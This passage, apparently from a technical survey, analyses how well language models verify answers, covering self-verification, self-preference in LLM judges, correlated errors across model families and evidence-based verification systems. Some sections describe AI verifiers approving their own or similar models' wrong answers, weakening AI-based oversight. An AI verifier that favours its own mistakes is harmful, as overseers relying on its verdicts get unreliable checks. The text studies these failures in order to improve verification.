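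The missing shortcut doesn't explain the low gain by itself. A verifier that recomputed all 16 entries would have high precision. It would sometimes slip and reject a correct product, but it would rarely accept a wrong one, because its slips would seldom produce the same matrix as the solver's. Perhaps the verifiers skimmed the solver's working instead of redoing it, or the solvers were right so often that there was little room for improvement.

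### Harder problems within a task

Models can also verify solutions to some problems in a dataset better than others. Zhou and colleagues split the problems in each domain into four equal groups by difficulty, measured as the average success rate of 15 models. As problems got easier, the true positive rate rose steadily in mathematics, knowledge and natural-language reasoning, but the true negative rate showed no clear trend.

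The rise in TPR fits the verifiers' apparent habit of solving the problem themselves, because their own answers are more often wrong on hard problems. Understanding the problem matters less for rejecting wrong answers, since a verifier and a solver that make different mistakes will usually reach different answers. The verifier then rejects the solver's answer for a bad reason, but the rejection still counts as correct. Comparing answers can't be the whole mechanism, because a verifier that did only that would reject nearly every wrong numerical answer in mathematics, and many of the tested verifiers accepted a large share of them.

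For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict, the true negative rate rose as problems got easier in all three domains. It stayed flat for models that don't reason this way. Most current frontier models do, so the flat trend may not describe them. The true positive rate rose as problems got easier for both kinds of model.

The effect on gain depends on the solver as well. Suppose the FPR stays at 40% while TPR rises with the solver's accuracy:

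| Problems | Solver accuracy | TPR | Precision | Gain | Error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 14% | 4 points | 90% → 86% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 67% | 17 points | 50% → 33% |
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 96% | 6 points | 10% → 4% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern matches the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, in which gains fell to 10 points or less at both ends of the difficulty range. On easy problems, the verifier in the table removes more than half of the errors among the accepted answers, which may make it worth using if errors have serious consequences. On hard problems, it discards many of the few correct answers, and most of the answers it accepts are still wrong.

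### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

The Sydney example suggests that a model can't check a fact it doesn't know. But a model can recognize a fact before it can recall it, much as people often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each phrased in ten ways. The models learned to tell true versions from false ones before they could produce the answer. With enough training, the gap between the two abilities generally closed, though it persisted throughout in one small model.

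After models were trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. When models were instead trained on a changed fact, they produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A verifier may therefore accept outdated answers about things that change, such as prices, office holders and software versions.

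Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognize facts that were well covered in the training data, but could do neither for facts with very little coverage. The gap appeared for facts with intermediate coverage. For example, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either ability.

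With these figures, the formula gives a precision of 87%, a gain of 37 points. A model checking its own answers is unlikely to gain as much, because the false scores in this test were altered versions of the true ones and not the model's own mistakes. GPT 5.4 is already likely to rate a score it has just produced as plausible. The choice of false answer also mattered on the weekly music charts, where models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

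The figures are more useful when the candidates come from elsewhere. Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of those games, and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that GPT 5.4, asked about each score separately, would accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither. This assumes that the two verdicts are independent, but even if that is only roughly true, checking both scores is more reliable than asking the model for the score directly, which gives a wrong answer half the time.

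This is consistent with the low gains on CSQA, GPQA and MMLU. On a multiple-choice test, the solver also only has to recognize the correct answer among the options, so the verifier's task is no easier. Verification can help more on open-ended questions about moderately obscure facts. If neither model has learned a fact, the verifier needs a source to consult.

### Claims with several conditions

Having the source is not always enough for a model to verify a claim reliably. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific evidence and asked whether a claim followed from it. A claim usually asserts several things, and it should pass only if the evidence supports all of them. Most benchmarks create false claims by changing one prominent element, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model can catch them by checking only the most prominent part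 of the claim.

To test whether models take that shortcut, Liu and colleagues built false claims in which the prominent part is true and the error appears only when the reader combines several pieces of evidence, such as two columns of a table. They tested eight proprietary models on clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, with about 200 such claims in each domain. Every model rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false claims, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The smallest drops could be chance at this sample size, but many exceeded 10 points.

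Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, on charts, where its rejection rate fell from 87% to 61%. It accepted 76% of true claims. If half of all claims are true, its precision is 86% when the false ones are of the ordinary kind and 66% when they are of the new kind. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by only 2 to 5 points, but it accepted only 56% of the true claims about charts, and a model that rejects many claims will look robust on any test made only of false ones.

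Sudoku also has many conditions that must all hold, but models verify it comparatively well. Its rules are stated, and a verifier can test each one separately. With the scientific claims, the verifier first has to work out what the conditions are and then infer whether they hold. When Liu and colleagues gave models a list of the relevant observations, it produced no consistent improvement, but an explanation of how the observations fit together did, so finding the facts was not the main obstacle. Verifiers are therefore better suited to tasks where the requirements for a correct answer can be written down as separate checks.

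### When models verify worse than they solve

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper subtitled "When Verification is Harder Than Solving", reports that models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise right.

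A verifier can be less accurate than the solver and still help. On a test set where half of the answers are wrong, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier with the same rates still lowers the error rate from 10% for all answers to under 4% for accepted ones. The finding about small errors is more worrying, because most of a strong solver's mistakes may be small. If the FPR on those mistakes were 80%, 91% of accepted answers would be correct, compared with 90% without a verifier.

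Models can also miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, then graded the solutions, with instructions and examples showing that such flaws should lose marks. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of damaged solutions in which it noticed that something was wrong ranged from 25% (o1) to 83% (Claude Fable 5).

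The same models did well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with a wrong answer. Their written reasoning suggests why they accepted flawed solutions with correct answers. They often solved the problem first, saw that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. Sun and colleagues tested this on flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted. They replaced each model's internal representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, which supports this explanation.

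Accepting these solutions is not an error for a system that needs only the right answer. Verifier gain counts an answer as correct regardless of the reasoning, so solving the problem again and comparing answers is a good strategy when the verifier can solve it. This strategy fails when the reasoning itself must be sound, as in a proof, a legal analysis or a student's homework. Whether some of the failures count as failures also depends on how strict a grader should be. The 195 people who took a similar test detected 75% of the flawed solutions, close to the 81% of problems they solved, but they too were near chance on solutions with a missing step.

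Models can also be too strict about reasoning. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three open-weight models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning) valid linear-equation solutions written in an unusual form. The models rejected 76% to 85% of them, although they did well on solutions in the standard form. A verifier can check the answer to a linear equation by substituting it into the equation. A system that needs only the answer should therefore have the verifier check the answer alone, since checking every step can lead it to reject valid solutions.

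Real workloads usually mix different kinds of tasks, and the overall gain from verification can hide differences between them. Suppose half the questions are arithmetic and half are factual, and the solver is right 60% of the time on both. The verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% on arithmetic, and a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 70% on factual questions. The overall gain is 14 points, but the gain is 27 points on arithmetic and only 3 on factual questions. Running the verifier only on arithmetic would halve the number of answers it checks and keep nearly all of the benefit.

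## Letting a model verify its own answers

Self-verification is the easiest kind to set up because it only requires prompting the same model again. In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, it brought smaller gains than intra-family or cross-family verification. Better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, though a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost nothing, possibly because these models already check their work unprompted while solving.

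An author's label can't have caused this, because the verifier prompt presented every answer as a student's.

Part of the difference may arise because a strong model has fewer errors to filter out of its own answers. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, models in other families are right 55% of the time, and the model verifies all of their answers and its own with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 18 points for the other models but only 8 for itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that strong solvers make errors that are harder for any verifier to catch, so a strong model's high FPR on its own answers does not necessarily come from a bias toward them.

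In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own and each other's solutions. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors when grading Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result may reflect errors that were harder to spot rather than a blindness to its own mistakes.

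### Separating own errors from convincing errors

To tell these apart, several models have to judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight vision-language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In ordinary self-verification, with each verdict given in a fresh session, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average and only a little over 80% of their correct ones. Since about 41% of their answers were correct, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

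All six models then judged every wrong answer from all six, 20,394 answers in total, without being told who had written them. That makes 122,364 verdicts, and every acceptance among them is a false one. Jin and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic model, which in simplified form is

log-odds of acceptance = verifier + author + dataset + own-error effect + question effects

The verifier term is high for a lenient model that accepts many wrong answers from any model. The author term is high for a model whose wrong answers are convincing to verifiers in general. The own-error effect applies only when a model verifies its own answers, and it measures what the other terms don't explain. The question effects account for questions and individual answers that fool most verifiers, and for questions on which one particular verifier accepts almost any answer.

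Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose an average verifier accepts half of an average model's errors, which is odds of 1. If one model's leniency as a verifier triples those odds, and the persuasiveness of its errors doubles them, it should accept its own errors at odds of 6, or 86% of the time. If it accepts 95% of them, the odds are 19, and the own-error odds ratio is 19/6, or about 3.2. Simply comparing acceptance rates would attribute the whole excess to self-verification, including the part due to leniency and persuasive errors.

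All six models had odds ratios well above 1, from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would accept 70% of its own at the low end of this range and 90% at the high end. If it accepts 90% of the other models' errors, the increase is smaller, to 95% at the low end and 99% at the high end.

A second, smaller experiment used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and measured the excess in percentage points:

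| Verifier | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |

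The models also favored their own correct answers, by 10 points on average, compared with 18 points for their wrong ones. Self-verification therefore raises both the TPR and the FPR, but the FPR more. If a solver is right half the time, a verifier with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 50% on other models' answers would give a gain of 8 points. Adding 10 points to the TPR and 18 to the FPR would cut that gain to 4 points.

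The difference between wrong and correct answers is less certain than the own-error effect, because Gemma-4 accounts for much of the difference and the other five models average only about 3 points. The odds ratios come from far more data, but they describe small models looking at medical images. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones, so 71.0% is not a typical rate for other work.

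### Shared ignorance

A model can be more likely to accept its own mistake even when it can't tell that the mistake is its own. The simplest explanation is that it makes the same mistake again. If a model takes a harmless shadow on an X-ray for a fracture when it answers, it will probably do so when it checks.

Jin and colleagues tested this by asking the models to retry the questions they had got wrong, in a new session without seeing their first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was correct only 8.3% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, where only one other answer is possible, the figure was still only 13.9%.

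A verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers will accept its own mistake whenever it repeats the mistake, but it will accept another model's mistake only if it makes the same one. This is enough to produce an own-error effect even if the model has no preference for its own work. Solving the problem again also explains why the verifiers favored their own correct answers, since a model is more likely to reach a correct answer again if it found that answer the first time. Ruling out a preference for its own work would require comparing a verifier's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on the same wrong answer written by another model. The mixed-effects model doesn't include that comparison, and Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

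LLM judges choosing between two answers often pick their own even when the other is better, which several papers have called self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four of those experiments with a control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning on average, only 7 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, poor judgment on questions the judge had failed accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

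On AlpacaEval, the control removed the whole effect for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but left 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. Even this remainder could be shared ignorance, because a judge may favor its own mistake over a different mistake on the same question.

### Anchoring on the conversation

A model may also be able to recognize a mistake but leave it uncorrected because of where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Llama would point out the error when a user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but would stop without correcting it when the same claim was already in its reply.

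Tsui's "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the error is in its own reply to its success rate when the error is the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% over 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length, on tasks ranging from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The blind spot was small or negative for models trained to reason at length.

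Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. Tsui also shifted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward those that occur when the error is in the user's message. Both models then corrected more errors, so they evidently already had the knowledge they needed.

The two conditions differ both in who appears to be speaking and in whether the model begins a new reply or continues one it could end, so the experiment doesn't show that models protect their own work. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about conversational role, not about authorship. The inserted errors were also ones the models could often recognize. Of the mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when the mistake was moved to the user's message. That is a lower bound on what they could have caught, but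 they missed at least 89% in both places, as would be expected if the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also kept the model from recognizing it.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new session, which takes very little effort and makes the model read the work as outside input. The paper suggests that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session can't be the whole solution, because Jin and colleagues used one for every verdict and still found the own-error effect.

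In a fresh session, the model also still sees the proposed answer, and it may favor whatever answer it sees. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer and showed it a conflicting answer instead. It accepted the conflicting answer too in 73% of cases. When the two answers were yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A verifier that accepts contradictory answers this often is of little use for checking its own answers or anyone else's. Asking about the opposite answer as well is a simple way to test for this problem.

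### Preference for familiar text

A third possibility is that models favor text that resembles what they would write. Researchers measure this familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge should not favor its own text over other text with the same perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ran this check on nine open-weight judges, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favors its own output. The ratio was 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, so something other than familiarity contributed to self-preference there. It was only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge recognized the output as its own.

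In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored identical work differently depending on whether they were told it was their own or another model's. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because the text was the same. Without labels, self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the quality of the work and how harshly each judge scored. A system should therefore leave the author's name out of the verifier's prompt, as Lu's and Jin's experiments did.

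These explanations can all be true at once, and their importance depends on the setup. Anchoring on the conversation matters when a model reviews its work in the same session, and authorship labels matter when the prompt contains them. Both are easy to remove. In a fresh session without labels, shared ignorance is probably the largest remaining cause, at least for questions with short answers, where there is little style to recognize. Changing the prompt's tone won't fix that, because the model needs information that it didn't use the first time.

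### What happens over several rounds

If a system uses the verdicts to revise answers, a false acceptance can mislead the solver as well as the user. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which the solver received the verifier's verdict and explanation and then answered again. Of the answers that started out wrong, the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the dataset, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval.

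It also made some correct answers wrong, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The prompt may be part of the cause, because its template includes a request for a corrected answer whatever the verdict. But a better prompt would not have fixed the wrong answers that the verifier kept approving.

### Making the model look again

Jin and colleagues tried to fix self-verification without using another model. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks only the answers that the verifier has accepted. For example, it would recheck an accepted answer that the abnormality on a chest X-ray is in the left lung.

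1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. Say it now answers the right lung.
2. In the "Contrast" step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as which side of the chest contains the abnormal area.
3. In the "Measure" step, a fresh session sees the image and this question but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
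4. In the "Bind" step, another session receives the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. It doesn't know which answer came first.

The system keeps its acceptance only if the last step picks the original answer. The second answer doesn't count as a vote and only determines what the model should look for.

Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted (FPR) from 71% to 45%. The balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report imply that the share of correct answers accepted (TPR) also fell, from about 81% to 64%. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, MirageCheck revoked 44% of the acceptances of wrong answers and about a fifth of the acceptances of correct ones, which raised the share of correct answers rejected from 14.8% to 31.4%.

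For a solver that is right 41% of the time, the average rates work out as follows:

| | Answers accepted, out of 100 | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-verification | 75 | 45% | 3 points |
| MirageCheck | 53 | 50% | 9 points |

The gain nearly triples, but half of the accepted answers are still wrong, and the user gets far fewer answers. MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per question. In a test on two datasets, a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of the wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56% but also rejected more of the correct ones.

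In the five-round loop, replacing the ordinary verifier with MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, about where it started. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier approved at least once fell from 88% to 43%. MirageCheck therefore kept the loop from making the answers worse, but the loop still didn't improve them. For MedGemma, however, false approvals increased on three of the five datasets.

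Another of their experiments helps show what kind of extra information is useful. Five of the models judged claims about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, they judged correctly in 48% of attempts. Giving them the coordinate that settled the question raised this to 57%. When they were given the other coordinate, equally accurate but irrelevant, accuracy was 44%. The deciding coordinate came from human annotations, though, and a deployed verifier would have to find such facts itself.

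### Verification with access to evidence

Many workplace tasks come with files that the verifier can search for decisive facts. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of verification with two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks came from five benchmarks and involved producing reports, spreadsheets, code and other files from a folder of source material. Each model attempted every task ten times, then verified its own attempts. It had no answer key or grading criteria, but it could search the source files, run code and recompute figures.

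The verification system, VeriHarness, has two investigators in separate sessions. One looks for claims the ten attempts disagree on and checks the competing versions against the files. The other looks for ways a claim shared by all ten could be wrong. In the paper's worked example, the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, citing a draft report, and one gives 120 million, citing the final report. The first investigator finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second finds that every attempt has the wrong currency, which should be euros. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and plans the corrections.

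The table shows average scores over the five benchmarks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The model reads the attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The model picks one, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
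| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the grader's scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

When the model only read the attempts, it gained a point or less, consistent with the results on self-verification. With access to the files, it gained about 2 points. The full system gained 4 points when it chose an attempt and more than 6 when it could also revise that attempt. This shows that the same model can be a useful verifier if it has something to check its work against, such as the files. A perfect choice among the ten attempts would have gained 13 to 16 points, so the model still missed most of the possible improvement.

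Some of the new information came from VeriHarness's library of 18 "skills", which people wrote using general knowledge of documents and failures in development tasks. One skill is to look for provided documents that none of the attempts opened. Without the library, the revised scores fall to 51.3 and 53.8. A simpler agent with the same files and tools, which also revises its choice, reaches 50.7 and 53.1. The two investigators and the third session therefore add less than a point by themselves, and the skills add about 2. Someone building such a verifier should probably start with file access and a list of known mistakes before working on how to arrange the sessions.

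Language models graded much of this work, and some of the graders came from the same family as the model being tested. That could inflate the scores if graders favor output revised by a related model. But SpreadsheetBench 2 compares finished spreadsheets with reference versions cell by cell, and the gains there were still 4.9 and 4.2 points.

The gains came mostly from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared the attempt that VeriHarness chose with the average of all ten attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the chosen attempt scored 6.1 points higher on the 262 tasks with conflicting answers, but only 0.6 points higher on the 154 where all ten gave the same answer. The verifier can use disagreements to decide which claims to check, and often at least one attempt has the disputed claim right. This was true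 of 74% of disputed claims, although the most common version was right in only 47%.

Agreement was a poor sign of correctness, since 34% of the claims shared by all ten attempts were wrong. The investigator assigned to these claims never rejected a correct one, but it accepted many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct and missed a mistake in a later step. The evidence against these shared errors was available, but the model failed to identify it as something to check.

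Choosing an attempt with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, and revising the chosen attempt cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of generating the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so generating ten attempts at a task cost far more than choosing among them.

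## Using a different model as the verifier

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work, an obvious remedy is to have another model check it. Lu and colleagues found that verification brought the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, smaller gains when it was a different model from the same family, and the smallest when the solver checked its own work. The differences were clearest for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues therefore advise choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver.

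The advice may well be right, but the comparison supporting it is weaker than it looks because each setting pairs a verifier with different solvers.

### A cross-family advantage without any bias

Suppose one family contains a strong model that solves 80% of problems, and another contains a weak model that solves 40%. Both accept 90% of correct answers. The strong model accepts 20% of wrong answers and the weak one 70%, no matter which model wrote them, so neither favors its own work. The gains are:

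| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier | 15 points | 35 points |
| Weak verifier | 4 points | 6 points |

Self-verification gains 15 and 6 points, or about 10 on average, while cross-family verification gains 35 and 4, or about 19. Both solvers do best with the strong verifier, which for the strong solver means checking its own solutions. The cross-family average is high only because it includes the strong verifier checking the weaker solver, which has the most errors to remove.

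Lu and colleagues average each verifier's gain across the solvers in each setting, that is, along the rows of this table. Someone choosing a verifier already has a solver, so they need to compare the verifiers in that solver's column.

The FPR doesn't depend on how often the solver is right, so it is a fairer measure. Better problem solvers had a higher FPR on their own and their siblings' answers, but not on those of other families. This difference could arise without any effect of family. Strong solvers' errors are harder to catch, and a Qwen3 model's siblings are mostly strong solvers, while the other families include much weaker ones.

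The family labels are also a problem, because Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models count as three families. Of the 15 post-trained solvers that count as cross-family for a Qwen3 verifier, 11 are Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek models, so the large cross-family gains of Qwen3 verifiers come mostly from checking other models of Qwen origin. If shared ancestry makes verification worse, an unrelated verifier should do even better than these results suggest. If it doesn't, the gains must have another source, such as the solvers' lower accuracy. Base and post-trained versions also count as separate families, but this matters less here because only the analysis of post-training includes base models.

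### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also tested similarity directly, using the three smallest post-trained models from each of the four families, which gives 24 intra-family and 108 cross-family pairs, excluding self-verification. They encoded each solution as a vector and defined the similarity of two models as the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across families. Cross-family gains fell as similarity rose, but intra-family gains were too small to show a strong correlation.

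This doesn't show that similarity causes the false acceptances. A weak solver's garbled output doesn't resemble other models' solutions, contains errors that are easy to spot and leaves plenty of room for improvement. Two strong models often reach the same correct answer by the same standard method, so their solutions look alike, and the few errors that remain are hard to spot. Differences in capability alone could produce the whole pattern. The 132 pairs also come from only 12 models, each of which appears in 22 pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 132 independent pairs would. In half of the cross-family pairs, both models are again of Qwen origin.

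A second analysis in the paper's appendix partly addresses this. It measures similarity as the average log-likelihood per token that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. Lu and colleagues subtract each solver's average over all verifiers because some solvers write text that is predictable to every model. This also brings the analysis close to a comparison of different verifiers on the same solver. Across families, a higher likelihood still went with a higher FPR and a lower gain, which makes this stronger evidence than the main analysis. The verifier's own leniency could still explain the trend, since a model that assigns a high likelihood to all text and accepts most answers would produce it. Within families, the slope for gain was slightly positive, although Lu and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the main analysis.

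### Models that make the same mistakes

Similar mistakes matter more than similar wording, and researchers can measure them without asking any model to verify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

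Models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a much larger effect than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often.

These numbers give a rough idea of what a different verifier can achieve. For a verifier that solves each problem itself and compares answers, the FPR is the share of the solver's errors on which it is also wrong, multiplied by the rate at which their wrong answers agree. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the solver got wrong:

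| Verifier | Also wrong | Same wrong answer | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company, Helm | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Same company, Helm | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| Unrelated, Hugging Face | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Same company and architecture, Hugging Face | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| More capable, with higher agreement | 25% | 70% | 18% |

Choosing a verifier unrelated to the solver helps, particularly compared with using one that shares the solver's architecture. But on Helm, choosing a verifier that can solve more of the questions the solver missed helps far more than choosing one from another company.

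Choosing a verifier from a different company also doesn't guarantee that its errors will be different. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions that they had themselves answered incorrectly.

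In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) prompted nine open-weight models to judge whether 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The judges did not see the answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Their similarity measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right:

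CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (76 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.5. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options instead of only its top choice.

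Every judge accepted more answers from models that were similar to it. The correlation between similarity and acceptance averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

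The acceptance rate counts both correct and wrong answers, though, and similarity between the models should raise both. Suppose a solver and a verifier each solve 60 of 100 problems, and the verifier checks each answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. If their successes are independent, the verifier confirms 36 of the solver's 60 correct answers. If they make the same mistake a third of the time when both fail, it also accepts about 5 wrong answers, for a precision of 87%. Now suppose the two models mostly succeed on the same problems. The verifier confirms 48 correct answers, fails on 28 of the 40 problems the solver failed, and repeats the solver's mistake on 17 of those. It accepts 65 answers instead of 41, but precision falls to 74%. In this example, a verifier that differs more from the solver filters better but rejects more correct answers.

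Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. They also found that errors became more alike as models improved, even when the models came from different developers. Current models are far more capable than the ones they studied, so the benefit of using a verifier from a different developer may have shrunk.

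Newer results also suggest that errors overlap across model families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a frontier pool failed the same 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted fewer than one such question. The excess remained when the pool contained only one model per provider. Some of the 16 may not be real failures, because a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of LLM judges to label online shopping data. The errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so changing families reduced the correlation by only about a third.

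### Keeping the answers and changing the verifier

To isolate the effect of model difference, several verifiers have to judge the same answers. The smallest useful version has two models, A and B, that each judge the wrong answers of both:

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50% | 30% |
| B accepts | 40% | 40% |

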